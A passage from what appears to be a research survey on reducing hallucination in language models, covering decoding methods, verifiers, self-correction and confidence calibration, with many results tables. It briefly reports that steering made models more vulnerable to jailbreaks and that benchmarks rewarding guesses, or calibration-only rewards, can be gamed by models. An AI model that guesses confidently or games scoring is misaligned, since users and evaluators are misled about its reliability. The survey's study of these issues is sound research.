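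The results for Mistral-7B show how much the answer format matters. DoLa raised the model's multiple-choice score by 8 points in the test by Sakai and colleagues, but lowered its score for written answers by 11 points in the test by He and colleagues.

He and colleagues also ran the plausibility filter without contrasting any layers. On TriviaQA, the filter alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.1% to 44.1%, while DoLa reached 41.9%. The filter also narrowly beat DoLa on the other two models, so the contrast between layers added nothing on this benchmark. Any method that removed unlikely words would have looked good in these tests, because chance played a large part in the choice of words.

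Steering methods have had less testing of this kind. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that steering reduced faithfulness errors and, in standard tests, largely preserved the models' general abilities and related behaviour, but consistently failed to preserve that related behaviour under distribution shift. For example, models steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refused openly harmful ones but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) proposes testing each steering method at one fixed strength across many conditions, since a company is unlikely to readjust the strength for every kind of prompt.

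### More truthful or only more cautious?

A model can score 100% for truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to every question. Contrastive decoding moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward uninformative answers like this. As Sun increased the contrast strength from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

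The DoLa study by Chuang and colleagues contains an early example of this effect. When they contrasted LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B, truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but refusals also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the larger model followed instructions better. Contrasting the models magnifies any difference between them, whether or not it has to do with truth, so it probably made the refusal more likely.

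DoLa had the opposite effect on the same model. Refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose from 31.7% to 49.1% only because the model answered more questions. Users would have received more useful answers, but also more false ones (about 44 in every 100, up from 38).

Inference-time intervention made Vicuna give more uninformative answers, but these explain only part of its gain in truthfulness. Truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. The share that were truthful but uninformative therefore grew from about 4% to 15%. Li, Patel and colleagues reported this trade-off themselves and suggested that users set the intervention's strength according to how much they want to avoid false answers.

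### The same trade-off in models that describe images

A model that describes an image can avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined whether methods that reduce such errors make models better at reading images or only more cautious. They tested six methods on three vision-language models, which take both images and text. Two, VCD and M3ID, adapt contrastive decoding. VCD compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy. The other four methods adjust the model's attention or internal activity.

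The table shows results for the model LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs. The first column gives the share of sentences that mention an object not in the image, and the second gives the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| | Sentences with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 82.2% |
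| AGLA | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| AFTER | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| CAAC | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% |

With the three methods that reduced errors, the models also left out more real objects. With the two contrastive methods, the models mentioned more real objects but also invented more, and the error rate rose on all three models. Contrastive decoding made Sun's text model more cautious, but it had the opposite effect here. Fazli and colleagues think this is because it favours words connected with the image.

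Caution does not explain every improvement. On AMBER, another set of images, CAAC cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained errors from 31.3% to 23.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned hardly changed (48.7% to 48.3%). AFTER reduced invented objects in LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions of the photographs even though it made the descriptions longer. CEI, the most cautious method in the table, cut errors by a third while losing only about a seventh of the real objects. It is unclear whether that is a good trade, because Fazli and colleagues did not test a crude rule, such as cutting every description short, for comparison.

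They did test whether the methods improved the models' general understanding of images, using 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the MMStar benchmark. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. The benchmark may have been too hard for these small models to reveal modest improvements, since the unmodified models scored only 32% to 34% and guessing among four options would give 25%.

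## Do critics and verifier models catch the errors?

Critics and verifier models catch many errors when they can compare a claim with a document, run a program or test an answer against a rule. They are much less reliable when they have only a model's memory to check against, because they can repeat the original mistake. When false claims are rare, even a good verifier can flag more true claims than false ones.

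Unlike decoding methods, critics and verifiers work on a finished draft.

### One claim checked in three ways

Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's list includes Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used this example to show how a model can check its own facts:

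1. The model drafts the list.
2. It writes a question about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. Here it answers "Chicago".
4. It compares the answers with the draft and rewrites the list without Clinton.

Plain self-critique is looser. The model rereads its draft, describes any problems it finds and writes a new version.

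A separately trained checker compares the draft with a source. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), for example, scores how well a source text supports the model's text. If the source is a biography that gives Chicago as Hillary Clinton's birthplace, "born in New York" should get a low score, but if the biography wrongly gives New York, the false claim will pass.

The third design gathers its own evidence. The verifier Chakrabarti used to label claims, for example, splits an answer into single claims, searches the web for each one and marks it as supported or not. It could catch the Clinton error even if the model had firmly learned the wrong answer, New York, provided the search finds a good page and the verifier reads it correctly.

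### How many warnings are right?

Take a verifier that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In a text with 1,000 claims, 5% of them false, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings (about 30%) are correct. If 30% of the claims were false, the same verifier would give 310 warnings, of which 240 (77%) would be correct. So a verifier can do well on a benchmark full of errors and still annoy users of a fairly accurate model with mostly false warnings.

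This verifier can still be useful. Deleting everything it flags would cut the share of false claims from 5% to 1.2%, but would also remove 95 true claims. Its accuracy is only 89.5%, while a useless checker that passed everything would be 95% accurate. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the test is therefore whether a verifier beats the trivial rule of always giving the more likely verdict. That test is too strict where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Many researchers instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed. By this measure, the example verifier scores 85% and the useless checker 50%.

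Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts instead of writing text. Three of the six had almost the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, from 82.5% to 82.7%. The last two columns apply their error rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain a hallucination.

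| | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Warnings per 1,000 answers | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 65 | 34 (53%) |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 177 | 40 (22%) |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 321 | 47 (15%) |

A hospital might prefer gpt-6-sol, which would miss only three of the 50 bad answers, but most chatbot users would not put up with a warning on a third of answers. These problems would have been much less visible in the benchmark, where 35% of the answers were bad. The projection also assumes that the error rates stay the same in ordinary use, which nobody has tested.

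### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Early reports of self-correction were very positive. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of them to the way the tests worked. In some, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the model was right. Revision could then turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the key:

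| | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The earlier gains replicated when the models had the answer key, but that test did not measure self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and a model that used the key to rule out each wrong choice and guessed again at random, up to twice, would raise its score from 75.8% to about 88%. Without the key, every score in the table fell because the models could not tell which of their answers needed changing.

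Another gain came from a weak first prompt. Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its work, had raised the score from 44 to 67 on a task of writing text that includes given words. When Huang and colleagues ran the same prompts, the score rose from 53 to 61. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 82, and revision lowered the score to 75.

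Some methods also looked better than they were because they used more computation than the baselines they were compared with. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K using nine answers per question, while a majority vote over nine answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the literature and found no major study in which prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks under fair conditions. They concluded that the hard part is finding the errors, since models can usually fix a mistake once something reliable points it out. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, and included Chain-of-Verification in that group. For example, a list of politicians born in a particular place can be checked one name at a time, and it is easier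 to say where one politician was born than to name politicians born in that place.

### Did Chain-of-Verification work?

In the original tests, chain-of-verification removed many errors but also some correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it on the base model LLaMA-65B with 56 questions that asked for lists of people, such as politicians born in New York. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The reported doubling of precision, from 17% to 36%, therefore came from shorter lists.

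Other results were better. In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives about nine supported facts both before and after, while unsupported facts fell from about seven to three or four. On factual questions with several short answers, the model did more than cut text, since it also found more of the right answers (46%, up from 38%).

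Hiding the draft seems to help. On the politician lists, precision was 29% when the model wrote and answered its questions in one prompt with the draft in view, and 36% when it answered them separately. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which models tend to answer "yes".

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, later tested the method on a range of newer models. On average, it raised scores by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and lowered them by 1.4 on CommonsenseQA. It raised scores by 18.9 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but that gain is suspicious because the models averaged only 18.6% before any correction, and guessing should score 25% on GPQA's usual four-option questions. A poor first prompt or a scoring problem may have lowered the starting score, as in the Self-Refine case.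 The tests used about 100 questions per benchmark, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from any of the correction methods.

### Self-correction on recent models

The general conclusion from 2023 no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find, but checking them only takes care. Another task, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), consists of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form.

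| | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | HLE, first answer | HLE, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The gains on SAT look like real correction, because revision changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems. For two of the models, it never did.

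On HLE the models seem mostly to have switched answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of its answers right at first. Revision then changed 8.5 percentage points from right to wrong and 11 points from wrong to right. A model that could recognise its correct answers would not abandon about three quarters of them. When a first score is no better than guessing, even random changes can raise it. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a vote over several answers, so it is unclear whether a second pass is the best use of the extra computing.

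HLE is the closer of the two to a test of factual knowledge, so these results suggest that rereading alone is unlikely to remove factual errors. They also fit Sun's finding that asking a model to rewrite its answer without criticising it worked as well as self-critique.

### FaithBench and the trained checkers

Researchers at Vectara built *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) as a deliberately hard test for hallucination detectors. They collected summaries that ten models had written of the same passages and ran five detectors on them, including Vectara's own HHEM and two GPT models acting as judges. They kept only passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven people then labelled the hallucinations. After faulty passages were removed, 660 summaries remained.

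GPT-4 Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, at 57.7%. The open version of HHEM scored 51.4%, and guessing scores 50%. Even the human annotators sometimes agreed no more often than chance in the first round. Their agreement became good only after they discussed their differences, and then only for clear cases.

These scores understate how accurate checkers are overall, because the selection removed the easy cases. Suppose five detectors agree, correctly, on 900 of 1,000 summaries and split on the other 100. A detector that is right on half of the split cases would score 95% on all the summaries, but only 50% on a benchmark made of the split cases alone. The five detectors used for the selection are at a further disadvantage, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to hard cases.

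Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also ran the same kinds of checker on less selective tests. The table gives balanced accuracy when the checker reads a whole summary at once. The FaithBench scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because Tamber and colleagues left out borderline cases.

| | AggreFact (summaries by older models) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | FaithBench |
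|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The trained checkers carry over to other material with moderate accuracy. HHEM's 64.4% on RAGTruth is weak for a checker trained partly on other examples from that benchmark, though HHEM was also the smallest model tested. Giving it one claim at a time raised its FaithBench score to 66.7%. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar weakness on HaluEval, where HHEM averaged 55.8% on summaries and classified most of them as free of hallucinations.

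### A judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues responded to the poor FaithBench results with FaithJudge. Before it grades a summary, the judge model reads nine other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% this way, compared with 68.8% under the best prompt without examples.

On FaithBench, it caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). These rates are close to those of the verifier in the worked example. 92% of its warnings were right, because two thirds of the summaries were bad. If only 5% of the summaries were bad, about 24% of its warnings would be right at the same error rates.

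The method also needs people to annotate several summaries of each article first. That is practical for a benchmark, which reuses the same articles, but not for a product that must check an answer about a document nobody has labelled. Part of the gain may come from models making similar mistakes about the same article, so that the examples given to the judge already include the error it has to detect. On RAGTruth, the examples helped less with question answering (from 81.6% to 85.4%) than with data-to-text writing (from 75.1% to 85.1%).

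### When the checker shares the mistake

Two checkers catch more false claims than one only if they miss different ones. If each misses 20% of false claims and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 4%, or two of the 50 false claims in the earlier example, but if they have the same blind spots, both will miss the same ten. Researchers call this correlated error, and similar training data is an obvious cause. A model that learned a wrong birthplace from many web pages will write it, and another model that learned from the same pages will confirm it.

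*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. They also did so more often if both were accurate, so using two accurate models from different companies does not fully prevent shared errors.

The effect is strongest when a model checks itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh prompt. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

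Hiding the draft, as Chain-of-Verification does, did not solve this. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. In a narrower check that did better, the model named one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12% of the rightly accepted ones. Medical images are a hard case, and larger models may do better.

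*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that, among 14 models, those that hallucinate less also tend to be better at locating hallucinations, probably because both tasks draw on the same learned facts. But *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study that paired 15 verifiers with 15 answering models, found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake instead of contradicting themselves as weak models do.

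High confidence is a poor safeguard against error. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors while stating a confidence of at least 90%. They got better results by letting the strongest decision model settle most cases and passing the ones it was least confident about to another model. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, two points above gpt-6-sol, at a small fraction of the cost. The method did not help with contradictions within an answer, where the models' errors overlapped more.

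### Checks that do not depend on memory

Verification works best when something outside the model decides the result. A computer can run a program against test cases, and a failed test is evidence of an error even if the model and its verifier make the same mistake. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models improve their answers when given this kind of feedback. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover.

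Checking a claim against a document also works well when the claim is specific. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked up an image-captioning model and reported a gain of 6.2% on a standard score. The abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the error by comparing the two figures, though a human reader could easily have missed it.

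Verifiers can use search to check claims that come without a source, but this adds retrieval errors. At the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured for their search-based labelling, a text with 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, would get about 40 correct warnings and 152 false ones.

Kamoi and colleagues also criticize some studies for an unfair comparison, in which the model writes its first draft from memory but can search while revising. An improvement then shows that search helps, which research on retrieval had already shown. To credit the verifier, a researcher has to let the model search before writing the first draft too, and then see whether checking still corrects any errors.

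## Does training a model to know its limits carry over to new subjects?

Training a model to recognise its limits carries over only partly to new subjects. A model trained on one subject usually becomes somewhat better at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones on other subjects, but its stated confidence there is often still far too high. The training carries over best between similar tasks, and training on a wide mix of subjects helps.

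This approach is attractive because it needs less computation than a verifier, which has to check every answer separately. A trained model gives its own warning along with the answer.

### Three kinds of training

Suppose a model is right about 30% of the time when people ask it about medieval queens. Developers can respond in three ways:

- Confidence training teaches the model to add "30% sure" to such answers.
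- Refusal training collects questions that the model gets wrong and teaches it to reply "I don't know" or "I am unsure" to questions like them.
- Reinforcement learning has the model answer many questions, scores each answer, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and put abstentions in between.

All three need questions with known answers. Developers have plenty of these for maths and trivia but few for most of what users ask, so the value of the training depends on how well it transfers.

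### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

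Brier = (1/N) Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Here q_i is the stated confidence, and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

A good overall ECE can hide poor calibration in one subject. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the law questions right, for a total of 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its overall ECE is 0, but its ECE on law alone is 0.20, and a lawyer who trusted the 70% would find 50 errors where she expected 30. If the model instead assigned 90% to history and 50% to law, its overall ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

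### The first transfer tests

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to train GPT-3 to state a confidence after each answer. They set the target confidence to GPT-3's actual accuracy on each type of question. They then tested the model on two new sets, one of multiplication and division questions and one of questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy on the second set was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions.

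The researchers compared the trained model with a rule that gave every answer the same confidence, set to the best value for the training questions. They kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so accuracy could not change. On the questions with several answers, the trained model beat the rule, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.34. On multiplication and division it only matched the rule (0.155 against 0.153), and its calibration error, on a measure similar to ECE, was more than twice the rule's. Their claim that the model stayed "moderately calibrated" applies to new kinds of arithmetic, a much smaller step than a new subject.

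Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a bigger change of subject. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from a model with 52 billion parameters, then trained it to predict, before answering, what share of its answers would be right. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. The second column is for a version also trained on the next three tasks in the table, so only GSM8K was new to it.

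| | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic (lower is better). It was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and on LAMBADA it predicted that it would fail nearly every question. Broader training improved the ranking on GSM8K but made the model overconfident instead of underconfident.

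### Refusal training

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked a model every training question once and separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. They then trained it on the correct answers to all the questions, adding "I am sure" to the answers it had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. They called the resulting ability to refuse a "meta-skill" that generalises to other tasks.

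In one study, refusal training, which teaches a model to know its limits, carried over to new subjects mainly in the largest of three models. The models were trained on half of the subject areas in two datasets, ParaRel (factual questions) and MMLU (exam questions), and tested on the other half. They were scored on average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. With 13 billion parameters, refusal training beat ordinary training by 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU. With 3 and 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The 13-point gain is largely due to a weak baseline. On ParaRel, the largest model scored 77.3 with refusal training but only 64.1 with ordinary training, while the middle model scored 78.1 with ordinary training.

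The researchers also trained on five datasets together and tested on HaluEval, where their method again did better. But HaluEval took its questions from HotpotQA, one of the five, so this was a weak test of whether the training carries over to new subjects.

Refusal data can also go out of date, since the labels record what the model could answer before training began. Yona and colleagues point out that if the model has since learned a fact, an "I don't know" label on that fact teaches the model to express doubt it should not have.

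### Confidence training on larger models

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider scale with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked each training question several times, measured how often the answers agreed, and converted that agreement into the accuracy usually associated with it. They then trained the models to state this figure after a single answer. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after training on the first three datasets together.

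| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (new, medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (new, law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

ECE fell by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, on familiar subjects. On new subjects it fell by only 0.03 on average, and on TruthfulQA it rose. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because the new datasets started with much lower ECE, which left less room to improve. AUROC rose on all three new datasets, but only by 0.04 to 0.06. Accuracy hardly changed because the training did not teach the model any new facts.

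The skill also failed to transfer between two tasks. Training a model to rate single answers did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to choose did not improve its ratings. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks reduced the error on new subjects further, to 0.15 for medicine and law and 0.13 for TruthfulQA, though the TruthfulQA error was still higher than before any training.

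### Rewarding calibrated answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty, in a method they call RLCR:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. The researchers proved that the best strategy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right and state the true probability that it is right. The reward has to include correctness because a model rewarded only for calibration could score perfectly by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

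They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on HotpotQA and on maths. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, later trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward on about 40,000 maths problems, as a baseline for their own method. The table compares the reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. In these tests, the models answered every question and stated their confidence in each answer.

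| Trained by | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues | Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
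| Ni and colleagues | Maths | Maths | 60.2% | 53.9% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Ni and colleagues | Maths | Five factual datasets | 31.1% | 31.2% | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The gain transferred in all three cases, including one with a different team and a newer model. That makes it one of the better-supported results in this field. However, Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is large. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, the model was right on 31% of the factual questions but stated an average confidence of 62%. Its AUROC rose from 0.58 before any reinforcement learning to 0.67, which is still too low to withhold wrong answers without also withholding many right ones.

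The two teams disagree about how much the training reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on the subject they trained on, while Ni and colleagues report a loss of 9.9 points in maths. They measured this against a model that scored 63.8% without having to state its confidence. The loss is 6.3 points when measured against the same model required to state its confidence, which is the comparison in the table. Four of the five maths tests had only 30 to 45 problems.

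Ni and colleagues avoid the conflict by leaving the model unchanged and training a small separate network on its internal activity, much like a probe. In their own test of this method, the network trained on maths had an ECE as low as 0.10 on the factual questions.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a model on maths and tested it on factual questions. They trained the model, which has only 4 billion parameters, to state its confidence, and its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpreted this as evidence that the skill transfers. But the small model got far fewer questions right, and a model that is usually wrong can be well calibrated just by stating low confidence every time.

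### Which tasks share the skill?

The clearest success involves a simpler decision, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach small models to make this choice before answering. Before training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters chose to solve every one of 722 Python problems, although only 56% of its solutions worked. After training on maths alone, it chose to hand off 17% of the problems. Its score for choosing correctly (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and its coding did not get worse.

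Part of that rise was easy to achieve, because a model that never passes anything on starts with a very low score. Stronger evidence is that the model's choices followed its own success rate on each problem more closely than they followed another model's, so it had learned more than which problems are hard in general. Transfer from maths to science was weaker. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.42 on science untrained, 0.51 after maths training and 0.64 after science training.

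The form of training also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained models by imitation to produce only the label "solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from transferring confidence signals between factual recall, logic and maths, although the signals did transfer between datasets that need similar reasoning. Maths and coding, for example, both require working through steps, while recalling a birthday does not. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found the same limit on transfer for AI agents, but its broadest calibrator, trained on seven datasets together, gave the best calibration on GAIA, a set of complex agent tasks left out of the training. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewards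 retrieval systems for both calibration and abstention. How well this training transferred between three sets of questions depended on which set was used for training and which for testing.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

OpenAI argued in 2025 that hallucination persists partly because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can gain a point and never lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined used this rule, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

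For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions, with a 10% chance of guessing any of the others correctly. If one model abstains on the remaining 40 while the other guesses and gets four right and 36 wrong, the guessing model ranks higher on an accuracy leaderboard, 64 to 60. Similarly, in the earlier SimpleQA comparison of two OpenAI models, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5 mini despite giving about three times as many wrong answers.

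The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) The expected scores are then:

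| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |

In the leaderboard example, the honest model would keep its 60 points and the guesser would fall to 64 − 108 = −44. Some exams have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the same rule with t = 0.5. OpenAI's additions were to state the threshold in the question and to apply the rule to mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test still rewards guessing.

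### Training with the same rule

Developers can also use such a rule as a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which again corresponds to t = 0.5. If abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1, training could not favour either. But a fixed penalty suits only one level of risk, and a doctor may want a much higher threshold than someone preparing for a quiz.

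Wu and colleagues tried to train one model for every threshold by varying t and stating it in the prompt, but the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, and too often when t was 0. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, repeated the training and saw the same failure. The replication was not fully independent, since both teams included researchers from ByteDance, but it helped identify a cause.

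The cause was a standard step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions. With t = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and with t = 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

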